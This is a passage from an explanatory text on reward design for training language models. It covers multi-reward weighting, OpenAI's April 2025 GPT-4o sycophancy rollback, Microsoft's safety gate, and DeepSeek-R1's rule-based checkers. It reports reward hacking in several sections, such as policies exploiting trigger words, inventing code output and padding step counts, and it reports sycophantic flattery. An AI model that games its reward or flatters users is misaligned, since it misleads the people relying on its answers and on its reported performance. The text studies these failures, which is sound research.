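For general chat on a limited budget, then, DPO was a reasonable choice, and the argument for scoring fresh rollouts is strongest for tasks such as programming and reasoning. These experiments can't separate the benefit of the reward model from that of the fresh rollouts, because PPO uses both and DPO uses neither. Iterative DPO adds fresh rollouts to DPO. In each round, the policy writes new pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on the results. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses it as a strong baseline for newer methods.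 Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers who want many rounds usually still need a reward model. It doesn't have to produce a scalar, as InstructGPT's did, and some developers have since replaced their scalar reward models with language models that write out their assessments.

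## Combining several rewards: the GPT-4o update and MAI-Thinking-1

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the score of a single reward model. Developers of later products want several things that one such score doesn't capture well, such as correct facts, a pleasant tone and refusal to help with crimes. They usually compute a reward $R_k$ for each of these $K$ aims and add them up with weights $w_k$:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,R_k(x,y)$$

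A new reward term can change what the policy learns even if its weight is small. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Response A points out the main flaw, and response B praises the plan. The existing reward model scores A slightly higher. The developer then adds a second reward that predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up, and gives it a weight of 0.2.

| | Existing reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total |
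|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | $0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.86$ |
| B, flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | $0.7+0.2\times0.9=0.88$ |

B now scores higher, because the weight times the difference in thumbs-up scores ($0.2\times0.6=0.12$) is larger than A's original lead of 0.1. Any weight above 1/6 would put B ahead. GRPO then magnifies this small lead. With only these two rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.01, so B gets an advantage of +1 and A gets −1, the reverse of before. A KL penalty softens the change but doesn't undo it. If both responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy goes from writing A 2.7 times as often as B to writing B 1.2 times as often as A.

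### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A few days later, in a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

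OpenAI's training already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

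OpenAI reports the new reward and the increase in sycophancy as facts, but only suspects that they are linked. It writes that each of the changes "may have played a part", and that it believes they jointly weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weights, identifies the primary reward or reports a training run without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't check the explanation. It is still plausible because, as the business-plan example shows, a reward can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight.

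Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The test therefore probably shared a bias with the new reward, because users who click thumbs-up on flattery would have approved of the more flattering model.

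By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the changes OpenAI then announced concern testing. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback early. For the reward, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

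### A gate for safety: MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes both a plain weighted sum and an alternative to it. The sum is

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+0.5\,R_{\text{lang}}-0.25\,R_{\text{len}}$$

$R_{\text{lang}}$ starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every non-English word in the model's reasoning, down to a minimum of 0. $R_{\text{len}}$ is the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, so long answers are penalized more on easy problems. For a mathematics problem where $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 or 0, the sum is always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, because a correct answer gets at least 0.75 even with the worst possible language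 and length scores, and a wrong one gets at most 0.5.

Safety is harder to combine with helpfulness. The training data contains harmful requests, which the model should refuse at least in part, and borderline ones, which touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. Language models acting as judges score each response in three ways:

- Policy compliance: whether the response breaks Microsoft's safety policies.
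- Engagement: whether it refuses, partly refuses or answers as it should for that request. Needless refusals lose points here, and so does complying with severe requests.
- Style: whether the tone is right, for instance acknowledging a difficulty without moralising.

A reward model trained on human preferences adds a score for general quality. It takes several responses together and predicts a rating from 1 to 5 for each. The score is the probability it assigns to a 5. If the compliance judge finds a violation, the response gets the minimum reward regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, it gets the weighted mixture of its scores.

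Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes the method as treating unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects in one reward, aggregated by the severity of potential harm. The gate accounts for the main difference in severity, because a violation removes a response's entire reward while a needless refusal only lowers its score in the mixture.

The next table compares the gate with a weighted sum for a harmful request. The scores are invented, and the sum weights compliance at 0.2 and quality at 0.8.

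| Response | Compliance | Quality | Weighted sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, well written | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions, badly written | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the plain sum, the well-written harmful response scores highest. Raising the compliance weight to 0.3 puts the refusal ahead, 0.65 to 0.63, so a large enough weight can correct the ranking. But if the policy writes only the two harmful responses, the sum still reinforces the better-written one unless quality has no weight at all. With the gate, both get the minimum reward, and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

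Microsoft AI adopted the gate after an audit of actual rollouts showed that 87.8% of the responses that broke policy still got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. The gate's weakness is that it depends on a single judge. If that judge wrongly flags a harmless answer as a violation, the answer scores lower than a needless refusal, even with a good engagement score.

For instruction following, Microsoft used a lexicographic rule, under which the reward model's score counts only when all the responses in a group follow the instructions equally well. This avoids putting the two rewards on a common scale.

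The finished model balances safety and helpfulness about as well as its competitors. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, human raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and preferred Sonnet in 45%. Against the larger Claude Opus 4.6 it won 43% and lost 52%. Microsoft's internal benchmark measures both safety on sensitive requests and helpfulness on harmless ones, and MAI-Thinking-1 had the better balance in five of eight harm categories. On about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, the success rates were as follows (lower is better):

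| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the prompt | 4.4% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 15.0% | 17.4% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8% | 26.4% | 25.1% |

The competitors' figures include any safety filters their providers run alongside the model. All these comparisons are with other companies' models, not with the same model trained on a plain sum of the rewards, so they can't show how much the gate contributed. Microsoft also kept adding training data for weaknesses its testers found, which probably accounts for part of the result.

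Microsoft applies a similar principle to releases. A new version must pass a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse on them than the last accepted version, and better results elsewhere can't offset a decline in any harm category. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

### When the scale of a reward decides

Microsoft gives another reason for avoiding simple sums, which is that the reward with the largest numbers dominates regardless of its importance. Dividing the total by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help. Take two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The covariance of the first with the total is $\sigma_1^2$, and the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. The correlation between the first reward and the advantage $A$ is therefore

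$$\mathrm{corr}(R_1,A)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version that allows for correlated rewards. In its example, the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives them correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the first reward barely affects it. The balance also shifts during training as standard deviations change. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts earn it, but only 0.22 when 95% do.

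Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its outputs in English scored 0.99 for readability. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 36% of the time. Standardising each reward within the group before adding them up raised this to 69%.

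NVIDIA's method, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe, does the same and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. For rollout $i$ the advantage before that last step is

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}$$

Suppose two rollouts are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first rollout receives neither reward and the second receives one, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. It gives the same advantages if the second rollout receives both. GDPO gives −2 and +2 in that case, because each reward contributes its own −1 and +1.

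GDPO also avoids the problem Wang found with small bonuses. Under GRPO, a bonus's weight cancels out when all the rollouts tie on the main reward. GDPO applies the weight after the division, so a weight of 0.1 still makes the bonus's contribution a tenth as large.

Standardising each reward separately doesn't recover every lost distinction, however. If two of three rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, all the totals are 1 and GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero because each rollout's two standardised scores cancel out, although Liu, Dong and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO helps.

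Their experiments do favour GDPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, while correct formatting averaged 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they dropped the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, correct formatting stayed at 0%.

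A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In some runs, the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct, which makes correctness a gate. The results on AIME, a difficult competition for school students, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
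|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. GDPO added 3 to 4 percentage points over GRPO, and the gate added 3 to 5, so the reward's design mattered about as much as the standardisation. Changing the weights was less useful. Cutting the weight of the ordinary length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, because staying short is much easier than being right.

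Other researchers have had mixed results with separate standardisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that separate standardisation kept a small model's accuracy near its peak, while adding the rewards before standardising made accuracy peak early and then decline. But in *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on programming with seven rewards and four model sizes, and found average scores within 0.2 points for the three smaller models. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, GDPO scored 1.6 points higher. Their method had a higher average score than both at every size. It keeps the ordinary sum of rewards and changes only the number GRPO divides by, so it alters how strongly each prompt affects the policy but not which rollout in a group scores highest.

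Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training small models on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed. When a policy exploits a combined reward, Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness. This remedy is compatible with GDPO. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains a model to judge the safety of AI agents, uses GDPO with three rewards weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and sets all three to zero if the response omits a proper analysis.

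Noise is a likely reason for the mixed results, because standardising magnifies small differences between scores even when they are only errors of the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that not dividing by the standard deviation improves results when rewards are dense and noisy, and makes little difference when a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong. A developer who standardises every reward separately therefore needs each one to be reliable.

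## Checking answers by rule: DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without a trained grader, and DeepSeek-R1, a more polished product. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes both. The term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is slightly older. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces it to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. But R1 popularised the method, which most open reasoning models now use. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an outside researcher calls R1 "quite influential".

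### Two rules and no demonstrations

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. These solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

The reward was the sum of two rule-based checks with equal weight:

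$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. The accuracy reward depended on the task. For about 26,000 mathematics problems, the model had to give its final answer in a fixed form, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek treated 22,000 multiple-choice science questions the same way. For 17,000 competition programming problems, it ran the model's code on hidden tests of correctness and speed. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

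Programming competitions often keep their tests secret, so DeepSeek made its own for 7,655 problems that it used to prepare R1's first training examples. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generate test inputs, including some large enough that slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed flaws in submissions known to be wrong. A language model helped to build the tests but had no part in the grading.

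DeepSeek says it avoided trained reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

Training took 10,400 steps of GRPO, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also became much longer, although the reward had no term for length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Memorised test questions probably don't explain most of the gains in accuracy, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad that postdates its pre-training data.

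### Reward models return in the last stage

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained model and first fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples, most of them cleaned-up R1-Zero solutions. It then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward for consistent language:

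$$R_{\text{lang}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency stayed stable with this reward and gradually got worse without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly, a small loss that DeepSeek accepted for readability.

After another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, came a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Rules still graded mathematics, programming and logic. For other requests, DeepSeek used two scalar reward models:

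- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, not people, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to reward length.
- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. It read the policy's reasoning as well as the final response, whereas the helpfulness model read only the latter.

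| | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, general requests | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage improved R1's answers to general requests most. The scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard may partly overstate this gain, because GPT-4 Turbo judges both benchmarks and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's own judging format. But human voters also liked R1. A week after its release, it tied for first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models.

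R1 made rule-based rewards standard, but DeepSeek still needed reward models for everything the rules couldn't grade. It used the two reward models only in the final 400 steps, because in a longer run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

### What a rule gets wrong

Answer matching most often errs by rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected way, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of such errors, cite an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten but mathematically identical reference answers. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. They rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics, although one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference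 was 10,000 or more.

Answer matching also rewards wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For example, a response that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so it receives a reward of 1. Multiple-choice questions are worse, since a policy that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time. Catching such cases requires a grader that checks the steps, such as a process reward model or a proof grader.

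Programs can pass tests and still be wrong. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems, and when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Tests for whole code repositories have similar gaps.

### When errors are random

Suppose that a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate, whatever else the response contains. If the policy is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is

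$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\,(1-b)+(1-p)\,a=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and GRPO's baseline removes it. When $a+b$ is below 1, the factor in front of $p$ is positive, so a more accurate policy still gets a higher average reward. At $a+b=1$, accuracy doesn't affect the average reward, and above 1, wrong answers get a higher average reward than correct ones.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 benchmark had a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of 10.4%. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives a factor of 0.90. A language model used as a checker had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, so its factor was 0.50. Even this checker ranks policies correctly. If the policy solves 20% of the problems, 62% of the answers the checker rewards are wrong, but it rewards 84% of correct answers and only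 34% of wrong ones, so the average update still favours correct answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is then

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q\,(1-q)}},\qquad q=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

The sign again depends only on $a+b$, and in their model of training, errors below the threshold slow learning but don't change the final result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with various checker error rates, and accuracy rose when $a+b$ was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. But false positives did more damage than false negatives. With $a+b=0.7$, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker.

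The formula suggests why. On a hard problem with $p=0.1$, a false positive rate of $a=0.1$ and a false negative rate of $b=0.6$ give a difference of 0.89, while swapping the two rates gives 0.62. When few answers are correct, frequent false positives increase the standard deviation of the rewards, and dividing by it shrinks the difference. The final scores also show that slower learning produces a worse model when training stops after a fixed number of steps.

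Other experiments with deliberate errors mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where $a+b=1$, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

How the errors are distributed also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on short programming problems. In some runs they reversed the results of every rollout on a randomly chosen share of the prompts. With 20% of prompts reversed, the score stayed within about one point of the clean run's 89%, and with 30% it was two points lower. Reversing the results of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score more, by nearly four points at the best checkpoint.

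When the checker reverses every verdict in a group, each advantage changes sign, but correctly graded groups outweigh the reversed ones on average. A unanimous group stays unanimous when reversed, so the model still learns nothing from it. Errors on individual answers, by contrast, break up unanimous groups. If eight rollouts are all correct and the checker wrongly rejects one, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −2.65. With an error rate of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one wrong rejection.

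### When the policy can find the errors

The derivation treats $a$ as a constant. If the checker's mistakes depend on something in the response, the policy can raise its reward by raising $a$ instead of $p$. For example, a checker might make only one kind of mistake, accepting any response that contains a certain word. If 1% of responses contain the word at first, the checker wrongly accepts at most 1% of all responses. But a policy that always writes the word earns 1 on every problem, while a policy that solves 80% of the problems without using the word earns 0.8 on average.

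Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers like this for long sums with decimals. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words. But a checker that accepted any response containing "Certainly" stopped progress at 64.3% accuracy, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

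"Certainly" and "python" led to different results because of the behaviour that came with them. The model could put "Certainly" in front of an otherwise sound solution. When it wrote "python", it tended to produce code and then invent the output, and training reinforced this behaviour too. Egashira and colleagues measured the effect by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would have given to the responses containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average usually died out, because the policy got more reward from correct answers than from the occasional response that happened to contain the trigger.

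The overall error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict the result of training. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. Accepting close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, reduced the error rate but made the result worse, probably because the policy learned to aim off in that direction. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely fixed a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

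These triggers were artificial, but policies have found natural ones too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model used as a checker that accepted stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs then became "Thought Process:". Models can also exploit a checker that is a program. One logic benchmark asked for a general rule but tested only the resulting labels, and some models listed the labels instead on up to 74% of the hard tasks. However, models don't exploit every weakness in a checker. In a programming experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on better tests didn't suffer and wrong programs didn't become more common in 800 steps.

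Fixing the rule-based checker can mean using a reward model again. One method in Gupta and Joshi's survey has a 1.5-billion-parameter model review the answers that the rule rejects. This raised the average score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. The method also rewards any wrong answers that the small model accepts, and its developers didn't report these errors.

### Random rewards that raised scores

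A reward decided by a coin toss has $a=b=0.5$, so by the formula the model should learn nothing from it. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that such a reward raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers produced gains of up to 24 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even for Qwen the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

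One explanation is the clip in GRPO and PPO. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token's old probability is 0.9. The upper limit is $1.2\times0.9=1.08$, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit of 0.72 matters. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but the clip stops some of the downward pushes, which leaves a net push towards tokens the model already considers likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and Shao and colleagues argue that the clip amplified this useful habit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that clipping mainly changes how varied the outputs are. It also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

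Another explanation is that the model had memorised the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The prompt format partly explains why Qwen's accuracy started low if it had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Qwen's own chat format made the model much worse before the reward training, so its starting score was probably too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the inside of the network and argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

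Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the answers in the wrong-answer experiment were correct. When they removed these correct answers and trained the same Qwen model again, its MATH-500 accuracy was 9 points lower than with clean data and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. This undermines the claim that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones, but it can't explain the coin-toss result, which used no answers.

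Memory is unlikely to explain everything either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, even though there was no real problem to remember. Apparently the instruction elicits useful behaviour that the random updates can reinforce. The cause of the original gains is still unsettled, but a large improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good. A run with random rewards and a run that rewards only the format are better baselines than the untrained model.

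### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a meaningless reward can bring out ability that a model already has, a correct reward may do the same thing more effectively. DeepSeek leans toward this explanation, writing that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that V3-Base had seen enough reasoning in pre-training to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

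Researchers usually test this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is 99%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the average pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

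According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR often improved pass@1 but left pass@$k$ at large $k$ no better than the base model's, and sometimes worse. Rad and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that RLVR can only reweight solutions the model already produces, because a problem the policy never solves gives no training signal. But their derivation treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on problems it sometimes solves could help it with ones it has never solved.

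*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss of solutions as fixable. It sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and, depending on the prompt, keeps the policy close to the base model during training. This preserves solutions that ordinary RLVR would lose but doesn't create new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that training can also move past the base model's limit if it overcomes the lack of signal on the hardest problems.

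The quality of the reference answers may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on clean data beat the base model at every $k$ they tested, but one trained on wrong answers was ahead only at $k=1$ and up to 6.1% behind at larger $k$. An RLVR run with a faulty checker or answer key could therefore look like evidence against RLVR.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still calls the question debated. It notes that base models already backtrack and check their work, and its subtitle describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

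The clearest evidence against a fixed limit comes from tasks with many steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on four tasks where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but their individual actions were no better on average. In the same situation, a trained 4-billion-parameter model chose the better action only 47% of the time on a programming task and 43% on a navigation game, but it did so about two thirds of the time right after a mistake.

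On a long task, better recovery from mistakes is enough to produce results that the base model would almost never achieve. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and a model completes each one with probability 0.8, including the times it has to repair a mistake. It finishes $0.8^{40}$ of its attempts, or about 1 in 7,500, and its pass@256 is 3%. At 0.98 per step, it finishes 45% of attempts. The more reliable model does nothing new at any single step, but the base model would almost never complete all 40. The distinction between new and more reliable abilities is therefore most useful for single answers, where a few hundred attempts can reveal most of what a base model can do. Recovery also takes time, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained models' lead shrank and on some tasks reversed.

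## Grading whole proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2 and NVIDIA's olympiad model

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, ends by restating the claim to be proved, so it has no final answer for a program to check. The grader has to judge the reasoning, either step by step or as a whole.

### Rewarding individual steps

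A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI trained one on human labels. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25.

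OpenAI used the model to pick the best of many finished solutions. On 500 problems from MATH, its picks were right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. OpenAI did not train a policy on the model's scores.

Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, needs no human labels. It cuts a solution off after each step, has a language model finish it several times, and labels the step according to how many continuations reach the known answer. Suppose the problem is to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 19, which gives 100, and the model writes eight continuations after each step:

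| Step | Continuations that reach 100 | Estimated label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 10 odd numbers | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 2. Their average is 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| 3. So the sum is 90 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Step 2 is wrong, since the average is 10, but two of the eight continuations corrected it. The label therefore measures how promising the solution is at that point, not whether the step is correct. It is also noisy. If the true success rate after step 2 is 25%, all eight continuations will fail about 10% of the time. Even this short solution needs 24 continuations.

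Such labels can still be useful for training. Step-by-step PPO with Math-Shepherd raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. But the labeling method needs a known final answer, so it can't label the steps of a proof.

Policies also exploit step rewards, which is one reason DeepSeek kept them out of R1. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of turning step judgements into a reward. One formula weighted the share of correct steps at 0.4 and the verdict on the whole solution at 0.6. The policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. A wrong solution with two correct steps out of four scores $0.4\times0.5=0.20$, and adding 16 trivial correct steps raises that to $0.4\times18/20=0.36$. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into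 a single step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures, including empty or nonsensical responses that received high rewards.

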